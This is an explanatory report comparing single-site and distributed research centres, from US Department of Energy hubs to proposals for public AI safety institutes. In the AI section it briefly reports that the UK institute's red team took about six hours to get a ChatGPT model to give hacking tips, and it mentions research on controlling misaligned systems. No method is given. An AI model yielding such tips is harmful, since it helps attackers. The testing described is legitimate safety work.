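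The centres differed in more than their layouts. SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, reported at the launch that they would work in different regions and with different plants. The Emeryville centre did much of its plant research on rice and *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, both of which mature in weeks or months. The Oak Ridge centre worked on switchgrass and poplar, which take a year or more. A team with faster-growing plants can run more experiments in the same time, so it will probably have more inventions to disclose, wherever its members work.

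Emeryville's lead in start-ups is even harder to attribute to its layout. The San Francisco Bay Area has more venture capital than Tennessee or Wisconsin. The institute's chief executive, Jay Keasling, had already co-founded a biotechnology company, Amyris, which leased space in the same building. Much of the institute's work was also in synthetic biology, where researchers can turn a useful microbe or piece of software into a product without planting crops.

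Some of Oak Ridge's advantages plausibly come from being distributed. It could test more than a thousand varieties of poplar in the Pacific Northwest and modified switchgrass in Texas and Tennessee, with partners who already knew those crops. It could also replace a partner when the science changed. But it had to standardise methods that people in one laboratory could have learned by watching each other.

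Having three centres brought another benefit, regardless of their layouts. Great Lakes treated plants mainly with ammonia and other alkaline chemicals, Emeryville used ionic liquids, and Oak Ridge tried to use little more than hot water. The three then tested their methods on the same batch of corn stalks and leaves, using consistent laboratory procedures. In Zollman's terms, the department kept rival approaches going long enough to gather evidence on each, and then got a direct comparison.

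## The energy innovation hubs and the rule of one central location

The Department of Energy let the bioenergy centres choose their own layouts, but it chose the layout of its next large centres in advance. In 2009 it asked Congress for $280 million to start eight energy innovation hubs, each with a team "working largely under one roof" on one problem, such as batteries or solar fuel. Congress eventually paid for five. None of them put everyone in one building, and the hub best known for its campus was the first to lose its status.

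### What the department meant by one roof

The hubs were the idea of Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a physicist who had worked at Bell Labs and later directed Berkeley Lab. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Administration Highlights Proposed DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) reprints much of the plan. The department modelled the hubs on Bell Labs, the Manhattan Project laboratories and MIT's work on radar. It wanted each hub's investigators "centrally located (one building)", though collaborators at other institutions could join as partners.

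The Manhattan Project is an odd example of research under one roof, because the bomb depended on several sites. The two laboratories that the plan mentions, Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, were more than 1,500 km apart, and the project made its uranium and plutonium in Tennessee and Washington State. People at each site did work very close together. The department also picked only famous successes, which can't show how often laboratories under one roof fail.

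Officials did not agree on how strict the rule was. AIP's *Uncertain Outlook for DOE’s Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) reports a House committee's complaint that the department's offices could not say consistently whether each hub would have "its own physical location or will be a virtual collection of researchers". Around the same time, a department official said that a central location was ideal, but that integration depended on the co-location of "intellectual leadership". This looser rule would be much easier to meet, since a hub might have a dozen leaders and eighty scientists.

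The softer version of the rule largely prevailed. The Department of Energy's *What are the Energy Innovation Hubs?* (2010) said that "ideally" a central location would house many of the investigators. The lead institution still had to provide the location. The department's call for a battery hub, *Energy Innovation Hub* (2012), required "a clear lead institution with strong scientific leadership and central location". It also required a commitment to good technology and frequent virtual meetings "when needed". The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force similarly described the rule as requiring a central location and, for a distributed hub, state-of-the-art telepresence (video systems that make distant people seem to be in the room).

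This wording did not specify how many people had to work at the central location. An applicant could offer a building for eighty scientists or an office for the director and a few deputies.

### Ten million dollars and no new building

The department would not pay for new construction, but a hub could spend up to $10 million in its first year on renovating laboratories, leasing space for five years and buying equipment. At the Crick's cost per person, $10 million would have built space for about 18 people, so few hubs could have afforded a new building even if the department had allowed it. In practice, a hub had to go where its host already had space or could rent it, as the bioenergy institute in Emeryville had done.

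The budget also gave applicants a reason to move fewer people. In the 2009 plan, the $10 million allowance for premises and equipment came on top of $25 million for the first year's research. By the 2012 battery call, the first-year budget was $20 million, including any start-up costs. A battery hub that spent its full allowance would have had $10 million left for research that year, while one whose partners stayed in their own laboratories could have spent more on research.

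State governments could cover costs that the department would not. Illinois committed $5 million to construction for the battery hub at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and pledged another $30 million, according to ITIF, a technology policy think tank. But such money draws hubs towards states willing to pay, which may not be where most of the specialists live.

Money for premises would not have persuaded everyone to move. The department funded each hub for five years, with the possibility of five more, and Congress had to approve the money annually. Tenured professors would have had to leave permanent jobs for a project that might end within a few years. The partner arrangement let them take part without moving.

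### Five hubs and their sites

The U.S. Department of Energy published staff numbers for four of the hubs in 2015. These numbers are totals for each hub and do not show how many people worked at its main site.

| Hub | Lead institution | Layout | Staff in 2015 | After the first term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar fuels | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Two main sites | 33 senior investigators, 26 other scientific staff | Renewed at up to $15 million a year |
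| Reactor simulation | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Leaders at one site, teams at partner sites | 75 to 100 full-time equivalents | Renewed at up to about $24 million a year |
| Buildings | Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) | Campus in Philadelphia, distant partners | Not listed | Lost hub status during the first term |
| Batteries | Argonne National Laboratory | Main site and partner laboratories | 61 senior investigators among 88 staff | Renewed |
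| Critical materials | Ames Laboratory | Main site and partner laboratories | 50 senior investigators, 38 other senior scientists | Renewed |

The solar fuels hub, the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis, worked mainly at Caltech in Pasadena and at Berkeley, more than 500 km away. Its researchers wanted to build a device that makes fuel from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide. The parts of such a device constrain each other. For example, a catalyst that needs a strong acid is useless if the acid dissolves the material that absorbs the light. On Olson and Olson's account, this tightly coupled work should be hard to split between two cities.

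The Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub Renewal* (2014) still required a "clearly defined central location", although only the existing hub could apply and it already had two sites. Officials refused to open the competition to others because a new team would need years to replace the staff, equipment and working relationships that the hub had built up. A physical centre can therefore make its funder reluctant to consider other teams. The renewal offered less money than the first term, but it also had a narrower aim, with less emphasis on making hydrogen, so the cut is not evidence of how well the layout worked.

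Of the hubs, the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL) took telepresence most seriously. It wrote software that predicts what happens inside nuclear reactors. Its core partners included four national laboratories, three universities and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. In CASL's *One-Roof Culture*, its managers describe a "virtual one-roof" approach, in which each partner set aside offices and meeting rooms for a local team from several disciplines.

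The hub was less virtual than its name suggests. According to CASL's *Organization*, the director, deputy director, chief scientist and heads of research worked mostly from one location at Oak Ridge, where the hub dedicated its headquarters in May 2011 (CASL, 2011). Many of its other researchers also had colleagues from the hub nearby. Its managers defined collocation as "a significant collection of CASL partners in one physical location", wherever that was, which could cover a working visit as well as a permanent office.

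By April 2013 the hub had video rooms at nine of its ten core partner sites. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Virtual Office Community and Computing Lab* (2013) describes cameras hidden behind the screen at eye level, so that people thousands of miles apart could look each other in the eye. April Lewis, who developed the system, said it greatly reduced the cost of collaboration, but the article gives no measurements. Eye contact also may not solve the problem Brucks and Levav identified, since they blamed the loss of ideas on people keeping their eyes on the screen.

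Penn State ran the buildings hub from the Philadelphia Navy Yard, a former naval base that had become a business park. Researchers could fit sensors to the site's old buildings and test ways of saving energy. But many of the people the hub relied on worked elsewhere. Its members also included Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Purdue University in Indiana, and Penn State's own main campus is about 300 km from Philadelphia by road.

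Congress criticised the hub's management in its spending bills for 2013 and 2014, and in the 2014 bill it stopped calling the project a hub. According to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, the department and Penn State then agreed to continue it as a $10 million consortium until the original contract ended. AIP's *House Hearing Finds Support for DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2015) attributes the hub's end to concerns about its goals, cost and performance.

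The battery hub, the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research, brought together five national laboratories, five universities and four companies (Shepard, 2012, *Team Led by Argonne National Lab to Receive $120 Million*). Its deputy director for integration came from Berkeley Lab, about 3,000 km from Argonne (Berkeley Lab, 2012). Appointing someone from outside Argonne could have helped the partners feel that Argonne did not own the project, though it also left the person responsible for integration a long flight from the main site.

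The critical materials hub looked for new sources of scarce materials, such as the rare earth metals in strong magnets, and for substitutes. Ames Laboratory in Iowa led it, and Oak Ridge was one of its partners. Staff at Oak Ridge hoped to extend the simulation hub's video system to it, and the laboratory's *Virtual Office Community and Computing Laboratory* confirms that they were asked to. The system was designed for sharing code and simulations, so it may have been less useful to people who worked with metals and ores.

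The solar fuels hub had fewer sites than the critical materials hub, but it disclosed inventions more slowly, with 40 in about five years against 39 in less than three. This may be because research on extracting or replacing metals produces patentable steps more often than research on artificial photosynthesis does. Only one of the critical materials hub's 39 inventions had a licence by 2015.

There is even less evidence on integration. The task force did not rate how well each hub combined its specialities. At a 2015 House hearing where the four remaining directors testified, one witness said that hubs could do in two years what would ordinarily take twenty. The witness had a strong incentive to say so, and checking the claim would have required giving a similar team the same money without a hub.

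### Why the hub with a campus was cut

The hubs' record seems to be only weak evidence against the rule of one central location. The hub with a campus lost its status within four years of its selection, while the hub that relied most on video won a second term with almost full funding. But both had a main site and distant partners, and they differed less in layout than in how they used it. They also differed in many other ways.

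The simulation hub may have coped with distance because software is easy to share between sites, whereas people who work on buildings need access to boilers, ducts and tenants. But this difference in the work doesn't explain why the buildings hub did badly. The battery and critical materials hubs also depended on experiments at several sites, and the department renewed both. The buildings hub's brief included modelling, according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *Department of Energy to Invest $366M in Energy Innovation Hubs*, so some of its work should have been easy to share.

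The buildings hub's goals are a more likely cause of its problems. The department also made the hub the centre of a regional innovation cluster, a package of grants meant to develop the local economy. That aim can conflict with research. For example, refitting an old office block may give work to local firms while teaching researchers little that they can use in other cities. The construction industry also has many small firms, so even a good design tool has no single obvious customer.

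The simulation hub had a much clearer job. American utilities were running 99 reactors, and the chairman of the House energy subcommittee thought the hub's software would help regulators decide whether ageing plants could keep operating. Engineers could compare the software's predictions with measurements from real reactors, and a distributed team has less to argue about when everyone can check the results this way.

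The two hubs were also led differently. The simulation hub's director had "full line authority" over all its work, and its teams followed a single plan with dated milestones. Oak Ridge, like other national laboratories, was used to running large projects this way. A university led the other hub. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force reported difficulties with "cultures" in large projects, especially those led by universities, and wanted those universities' most senior leaders closely involved from the start. The only other university-led hub among the five was the solar fuels hub, where Caltech worked with a national laboratory and did win a renewal.

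Politics also played some part. In 2009 a Senate committee endorsed the simulation hub on its merits but would support the buildings hub only if the department found the money in another account. Congress later singled out the buildings hub for criticism, though this was presumably partly a reaction to the hub's troubles. The simulation hub also drew criticism. Representative Dana Rohrabacher complained at the 2015 hearing that it was working on an old technology, but it kept its funding.

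Goals and management have the best support among these explanations, because people who had examined the hubs complained about both at the time. However, five hubs with one early failure are too few to separate the possible causes, since any feature that only the buildings hub had, such as its regional mission or its location in Philadelphia, matches the outcome perfectly. The case does show that a campus cannot rescue a centre with unclear aims. The simulation hub may still have lost something by working at a distance, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved in one building.

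### A leader on site

The task force heard from the directors of all the hubs and bioenergy centres, and from the officials who oversaw them. It mentioned the central location when describing the department's design for the hubs, but did not include it in its list of what makes a hub succeed: a high-level energy goal, a coherent research plan, measurable milestones, a strong leader and excellent programme management.

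The task force wanted each large centre to have a senior leader on site, respected by other scientists, who would run both the research and the project management. They also wanted applicants to name this person in the proposal. They thought such a leader mattered more in larger and more applied centres. A leader can be on site only if there is a main site, so the advice does not favour a fully distributed consortium. It fits the simulation hub fairly well, which had its leaders at Oak Ridge and most of its partners elsewhere.

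They also wanted a formal work breakdown structure, which divides a project into tasks and assigns each one, and a formal process for changing the plan. These can replace some of what neighbours learn by accident. A battery chemist who changed a recipe would have to record the new one and tell everyone whose task depended on it. But the process works only for links between tasks that somebody has foreseen, and it takes time, so a chemist who tries ten recipes a week will either stop reporting them or try fewer.

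The task force thought the department had enforced such discipline unevenly. It recommended mid-term reviews "with teeth", which could end a hub or cut its budget within the first five years, and gave the buildings hub as an example. It also said that making a new hub spend a fixed sum each year from the start was wasteful. A slower start could give a distributed hub time to settle its methods before it expands, and a hub in one place time to hire people who would actually move there.

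These recommendations rest on the judgement of experienced people. The task force did not compare hubs with different layouts or measure how much time their leaders spent on site. It also doubted that every problem suits a hub. Some problems are too small to need one, and for others it may be impossible to gather the resources into "a large, centralized Hub".

### Forty-six smaller centres

In August 2009, a year before it chose the first hubs, the department started 46 Energy Frontier Research Centers. Each received between $2 million and $4.5 million a year for basic research, and together they cost $155 million a year. Five hubs at their full $25 million a year would have cost $125 million a year, so the department was spending similar sums on two very different designs.

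The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board counted about 850 senior investigators and 2,000 students, postdoctoral researchers and technical staff in these 46 centres, at around 115 institutions. The average centre had about 18 senior investigators. It also spanned more than the 2.5 institutions that dividing 115 by 46 gives, because one university could belong to several centres.

Most of the Frontier centres spanned several institutions. The department required one institution to be in charge and expected many of the investigators to be based there, but it did not require a central location, as it did for the hubs. The director could also move money from one investigator to another, so the centres had some of the hubs' central control.

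External reviews in 2012 and 2013 found that the centres had made progress that would have been unlikely with a separate grant for each scientist. The task force called the design "very successful" and wanted other parts of the department to copy it, but found the hubs' progress less clear. These findings are encouraging evidence for small distributed centres.

This is weak evidence for large centres, though. A centre with 18 senior investigators has 153 pairs who might need to coordinate, while the battery hub, with 61, had 1,830, about twelve times as many. The Frontier centres also had an easier task, since they only had to produce basic knowledge, whereas a hub had to develop a technology far enough for industry to adopt it. Comparing the two programmes therefore cannot separate the effect of layout from the effects of size and task.

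Weak Frontier centres were also much easier for the department to close and replace than hubs, because each cost $3 million a year and had no building of its own. When the department reopened the competition in 2014, it chose 22 renewals and 10 new centres, so more than half of the original 46 were not renewed. The hubs applied for renewal without competitors, so the survival of four out of five is weaker evidence of their quality.

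### The hubs that followed

When the first solar fuels hub ended after ten years, the Department of Energy did not ask for another central location. Its 2020 call, *Research to Enable Fuels from Sunlight* (2020), gave priority to teams from several institutions, and its management and eligibility rules do not require people to work in one place. The battery call that followed, *Energy Innovation Hub Program* (2023), describes the programme and its management in much the same way. Both calls again ruled out new construction.

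| Call | Central location | Director | Number of hubs | Most that one hub could receive in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, 2012 | Required | Strong scientific leadership | One | $25 million |
| Solar fuels renewal, 2014 | Required | At least 80% of full time | One | $15 million |
| Solar fuels, 2020 | Not in the management rules | One person, for "a substantial amount of time" | One or two | $20 million |
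| Batteries, 2023 | Not in the management rules | One person, for "a substantial amount of time" | Up to three | $15 million |

The department stopped requiring each hub's team to work in one place, but it still required a single leader. In both later calls the director had to work for the lead institution, and applicants could not name two co-directors. This is close to the task force's advice, except that these management rules do not require the director to work alongside a large part of the team.

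The 2020 call also required the lead institution to do more of the work than any other member. In a hub of seven institutions, a lead doing 15% of the work could meet this rule if the other six did about 14% each. The rule therefore guarantees that someone is in charge, but not that the hub has a large main site.

The calls give no reason for the change. It may reflect the purpose of the new hubs, which were to do fundamental research, whereas the original hubs had to combine science, engineering and commercial development. Basic research can often proceed in parallel, and it has less need of an engineer nearby who can say that a material is impossible to manufacture. The department may also have concluded that distance mattered less than it had thought in 2009. The pandemic does not explain the change, because the department published the solar fuels call on 19 February 2020, before American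 laboratories closed.

In July 2020 the department chose two solar fuels teams. The Liquid Sunlight Alliance kept the partnership between Caltech and Berkeley Lab and added other institutions. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill led the second team, CHASE, whose members included Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. In September 2024 the department chose two battery teams and offered each up to $62.5 million over five years. Argonne leads the Energy Storage Research Alliance, with Berkeley Lab, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and twelve universities. Stanford University leads the Aqueous Battery Consortium, with the neighbouring SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and more than a dozen other institutions.

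All four are distributed centres with a lead institution. The task force suggested in 2014 that two or more hubs might work on a single broad problem, and the department has now taken this approach twice.

The old battery hub's project was due to end in June 2023, more than a year before the department named the new hubs. Scientists at universities and national laboratories could turn to other grants in the meantime, but a hub with its own building and staff would have had to keep paying for both or let people go.

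Of the original five, the simulation hub finished in 2020, and the critical materials hub continued past its tenth year as the Critical Materials Innovation Hub. The solar fuels awards of 2020 were for up to five years, so their first term was due to end in 2025. The battery teams are due to run until 2029 if Congress keeps funding them and they pass their annual reviews. On that schedule, they are a little over two years into their work in December 2026. New neighbours at Jussieu took about that long to publish their first joint papers.

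## One institute or a network for public AI safety research

AI safety research studies what harm advanced AI systems could do and how to make them behave as people intend. Several governments now pay for it, mainly through national bodies that test companies' models or fund outside researchers. The best-known plan for something larger, a European "CERN for AI", would put 3,000 staff and about 200,000 advanced chips on one to five campuses. Its supporters have good reasons for keeping the chips close together, but where the staff should work is a separate question.

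### The public bodies in late 2026

The UK has come closest to a single large institute. Its AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and tests leading models before companies release them. In mid-2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The government has since promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's main office is in London, and in 2024 it announced a second in San Francisco.

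The UK AI Security Institute also funds researchers who work elsewhere. It leads the Alignment Project, a fund that offers grants of up to £1 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The other funders include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026, the UK government announced the first 60 grants, in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). If those projects shared the whole fund of about £27 million, they received £450,000 each on average, enough for a small team for a year or two. The recipients are paid from the same fund but have no joint plan, so they work in parallel rather than as a distributed centre.

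The US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11 million. They also show that the administration asked Congress for $28 million for the centre for 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

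Canada set up its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of the institute's research programme runs through CIFAR, which funds scientists at their own universities, and part through the National Research Council. In the same month, nine countries and the EU started a network of such bodies. Its members compare methods and have tested some models together, but each keeps its own staff and budget, so the network has no joint research programme.

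EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes the EU's newest scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), as "a virtual institute envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* reports that RAISE will not create a new physical institute. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* adds that a further €600 million will pay for access to large computing sites.

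Little of the RAISE pilot is about safety. One call, the European Commission's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, funds a network of laboratories to apply AI to materials science. Other calls cover climate models and laboratory automation. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists a €17 million call for the part of RAISE that studies AI itself, which could include safety. RAISE is therefore a better example of how a government sets up a virtual institute than of public AI safety research.

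| Body or scheme | Where its researchers work | Published funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly London | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Their own institutions, in eight countries | About £27 million |
| US CAISSI | Within NIST | $10 million to $11 million a year |
| Canadian institute | Government bodies and universities | C$50 million over five years |
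| EU RAISE pilot | Their own institutions | €107 million |

### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed plan for a campus is *CERN for AI*, published in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI* describes Europe's public investments in AI as "far too scattered" and cites a programme in which 16 countries planned to train language models on a total budget of under €100 million. The think tank proposes spending about €31.5 billion over three years, with €4.5 billion going to staff and most of the rest to chips, cabling and data centres.

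The plan's range of "1 to 5 campuses" covers very different layouts. On one campus, all 3,000 staff would share a site. If the institute divided them equally between five campuses, about 80% of possible pairs of colleagues would work at different sites, and its researchers would have most of the coordination problems of a distributed centre.

In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations moved towards combining a central institute with a network. *Building CERN for AI* proposes two tracks. In the first, programme directors would fund teams at partner institutions across Europe for five to seven years, much as the US defence research agency DARPA does. In the second, in-house teams at a central facility would handle research that could help attackers, and projects that need "the sustained collaboration and knowledge-building that only comes from dedicated teams", such as training a very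 large model.

According to the blueprint, spreading some programmes across several sites has a political advantage, because it lets more countries benefit "without compromising on a single, optimal location" for the sensitive work. The US energy hubs had a similar difficulty, since a state that helps to pay for a centre usually wants part of it.

The think tank would employ "systems engineers", technically trained people who look for links between its programmes. For example, one team might put off developing an algorithm because it needs a new kind of chip, which the hardware team won't design until the algorithm exists. A systems engineer would notice this and get both teams to start. According to the blueprint, DARPA spent 7% to 9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. The same share of 3,000 staff would be 210 to 270 people, a rough indication of how much coordination a large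 centre needs even when part of it is in one place.

Others want a campus for broader reasons. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece, calls for "a pan-European research centre" on CERN's model, which it describes as very effective at transferring knowledge. CLAIRE, an association of European AI researchers, has argued since 2018 for linked centres across Europe with one central hub, which researchers would visit for limited periods. Of all the plans, this one best fits the evidence from the separations at Jussieu, which suggests that people need time together more to start a collaboration than to continue one.

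Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, was wary when the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI computing in 2025. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quotes him as saying that "instead of reinventing the wheel" the EU should make the most of what it has. He meant Europe's existing partnership of public supercomputers, which already serves researchers in many countries. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked the Commission in *RAISE the bar* for both a central talent hub and a network, and the Commission has so far paid for the network.

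### Computers in one place, people in several

The think tank's strongest argument for concentration is that training a large model requires fast connections between chips. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then combine their results before starting the next step, so a slow connection between any two groups of chips delays all of them.

Suppose each step takes 10 seconds of calculation, and then two sites have to exchange 2 terabytes of results. Over a link that carries 1 terabit per second, the exchange takes 16 seconds, so the chips are idle more than 60% of the time. Over a link a hundred times faster, it takes only 0.16 seconds. Engineers have ways to reduce the traffic, but these illustrative figures show why the Centre for Future Generations wants a few large campuses with very fast connections.

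Starting the training run from a laptop takes perhaps a millionth of the capacity of even the slower link. The chips can therefore be beside a power station while the people who use them work in several cities. The UK already works this way, with its AI Security Institute in London and the first two machines in the national AI computing programme in Bristol and Cambridge. Testing a language model doesn't require anyone to visit a data centre, whereas particle physicists had to send people to Geneva to build and run their detectors.

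The think tank also argues that computing attracts talent, because many academics left for companies to try ideas at a larger scale. This is plausible, but the attraction is access to the machines, which a funder can give to someone in Warsaw as easily as to someone on the campus. The case for a single campus is stronger for the blueprint's hardware programmes, because engineers need a laboratory for work such as designing chips with tamper-resistant features that would help outsiders verify how people use them.

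### Deciding what to study

Much of AI safety research is at the stage where distance probably does the most harm. The Centre for Future Generations calls trustworthy AI "an unsolved scientific problem", and researchers don't agree on which methods will still work when systems become more capable than the people checking them. This is tightly coupled work in Olson and Olson's sense. The contribution statements analysed by Lin and colleagues suggest that people in the same city are slightly more likely to conceive a project together.

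This supports putting a team in one room, but it is a weaker argument for a campus of 3,000 people, most of whom would work too far apart to meet by chance. By Allen's formula, two people 100 metres apart are a hundredth as likely to talk regularly as two people 10 metres apart. Ten researchers on one corridor would get most of the benefit of being together, whether the next team was across a courtyard or in another country. A shared campus would still help when two teams discovered that they needed each other, and funders can't predict when that will happen.

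Not all safety research is conceptual. The AI Security Institute studies how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks, how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse, and how people could keep control of a system whose aims differ somewhat from theirs. The last question still needs new ideas, but for many of the institute's other questions, researchers can write a test and run it again on the next model.

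The institute publishes Inspect, a free software tool for building such tests. A university group in Nairobi can use it to run the same test as the staff in London and compare the results. The Oak Ridge bioenergy centre took the same approach when it standardised its plant experiments, but standardising is considerably easier with software. Routine testing could therefore be spread over many sites at little cost, while the people inventing new methods would gain more from working side by side.

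### Access to unreleased models

Companies let the British institute test unreleased models, and they have reason to worry about who sees these models. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system, could run it without the company's safeguards. Test results can also be dangerous, since a list of prompts that make a model explain how to build a weapon would help anyone who wants to build one.

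Each extra site that holds sensitive material is another place to steal it from. If every site had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, a centre with ten sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one. The Centre for Future Generations would therefore restrict the most sensitive programmes almost entirely to in-house teams.

The security argument for a single site relies less than the others on studies of how scientists meet, but it applies only to the people and computers that handle secrets. The blueprint compares its institute to a building with public areas and secure zones, and the public areas could just as well be in other cities.

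How much security a project needs also depends on the kind of access it requires. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips. Such attacks mostly involve sending messages and reading the answers, which people can do over an encrypted connection while the weights stay with the company. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, usually need the weights or detailed records of what the model computes.

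Access to classified information may also depend more on nationality than on distance. Governments vet their own staff and are slow to share secrets with foreigners. A single international campus would have to negotiate clearances for people from many countries before it could show them anything classified. Linked national centres could each use the clearances they already have, but they would then have trouble sharing their findings with each other.

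### Salaries, and people who will not move

Public institutes compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. The Centre for Future Generations budgets an average of €500,000 a year for each member of staff. At that rate, and at €1.15 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million would pay for about 150 people, with nothing left for other expenses. But the institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as people in policy and operations, so many of them must cost it far less.

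Some people accept a lower salary for the work. The Star interviewed Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team and joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. At the institute, he can attack models before their public release, which few employers can offer. His example doesn't show how many others would make the same choice, and the article doesn't feature anyone who turned the job down.

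Supporters of a large institute say a critical mass of good colleagues makes up for some of the difference in pay. That may be true, but the higher salaries in the European plan come from its budget, and a network with €4.5 billion for staff could pay them too. A single employer does have one practical advantage, because it needs only one exemption from public pay scales, while a network of universities would need one at each.

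A single site also loses the people who won't move to it. The think tank itself names London, Zurich and Toronto as major AI hubs and says that Europe has no equivalent of Silicon Valley. A new campus in any one of these cities would require specialists from the other two to leave their homes, and perhaps to find a new job for a partner and new schools for their children. Let *m* be the share of a centre's first-choice researchers who would move, and *r* the output of a typical replacement compared with a first choice. The campus then breaks even with a network of first choices if working together raises everybody's output by a proportion *g*, where

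(1 + *g*) × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*) = 1

| Share who would move | Gain needed if replacements are 80% as productive | Gain needed if replacements are 50% as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 5% |
| 70% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |

Moretti's 4.7% gain for inventors when a city's cluster doubles in size would cover, or nearly cover, only the first row of the table. The figure comes from whole cities, so it may understate what a close team gains, and it leaves out the effort a network would spend on coordination every week. Still, the table shows why the number of people willing to move matters so much. In a field where few people can do the work, a replacement for someone who won't move may well be only half as productive.

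Safety researchers already work near each other in shared offices, which are cheaper than a single institute. Berkeley has Constellation and FAR.Labs, and London has the London Initiative for Safe AI. Researchers from different organisations rent or receive desks in these offices and keep their own employers and projects. A shared office needs a lease and some staff, and it serves people who already live nearby.

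Comparing these offices' members with researchers elsewhere is a poor way to measure the effect of sharing a space, because the offices select their members and people apply partly to be near friends and possible collaborators. An office with more applicants than desks could learn a lot about this effect by choosing randomly among equally good applicants, then spending two years following both those who got a desk and those who didn't.

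### Several approaches to an unsolved problem

The Centre for Future Generations argues for diverse research approaches, as supporters of a network might. It says most AI companies copy each other, so their approaches are "strongly correlated along the path of least resistance". It wants a public institute to pursue three to ten programmes that companies neglect. One might try to build systems that provably stay within mathematical limits, while another studies what happens inside ordinary models.

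The 2025 blueprint says that the institute would be worthwhile even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals. If each programme independently had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of three succeeded and a 65% chance that at least one of ten did. Sixty projects with the same chance would almost certainly include a success. But the Alignment Project's 60 grants are much smaller than a programme with its own computing cluster, so each probably has a lower chance of solving a large problem.

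The chances also stop being independent if all the projects make the same mistake. If every team wrongly assumes that a model's written reasoning shows what it is really doing, sixty teams are no better than one. Zollman's model suggests that partly separate groups are less likely to go wrong together, but dispersed researchers can still share an assumption if they read the same papers and apply to the same panel, which will fund many versions of an approach it likes.

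Both layouts can preserve rival approaches if the funder plans for them. The blueprint's five-to-seven-year programmes and independent directors would help on a campus. The funder of a network would have to check that the applicants really disagree.

The blueprint would also reserve at least a quarter of the institute's computing and staff spending for basic research. The think tank expects that without such a rule, money would shift towards research that produces quick results. This risk doesn't depend on the number of sites.

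### One leader or several governments

An institute with one site usually has one person whom a minister can question when something goes wrong, but a network can also have a single leader. The US Department of Energy still required one director when it stopped requiring hubs to have a central location. The British institute is mostly in one city but has two directors, who jointly signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

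The US centre shows how much can depend on one appointment. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director, according to ABC News. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June the US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

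The halt may not have covered everything. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre may have published the assessment just before the order, or the order may not have applied to Chinese models.

In the autumn the centre moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

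Either may happen, but the centre's mission is awkward even without the White House. It tests American models for dangers and must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. A finding that an American model is unsafe would help foreign governments argue for regulation.

The British institute is close to its government too. It advertises the prime minister's backing, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This closeness probably helps the institute get funding and the government's attention, but it would make the institute more vulnerable if a later government wanted less testing.

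Having several sites doesn't solve this problem alone. A distributed centre has one budget, so the government that funds it can silence ten sites as easily as one. Protection comes from having several funders, who can share a single campus, as CERN's member states do. The Centre for Future Generations would give representatives of the member countries control of the institute's strategy through seats on its board, but keep them out of daily decisions because it worries that they would otherwise favour projects that help their own industries.

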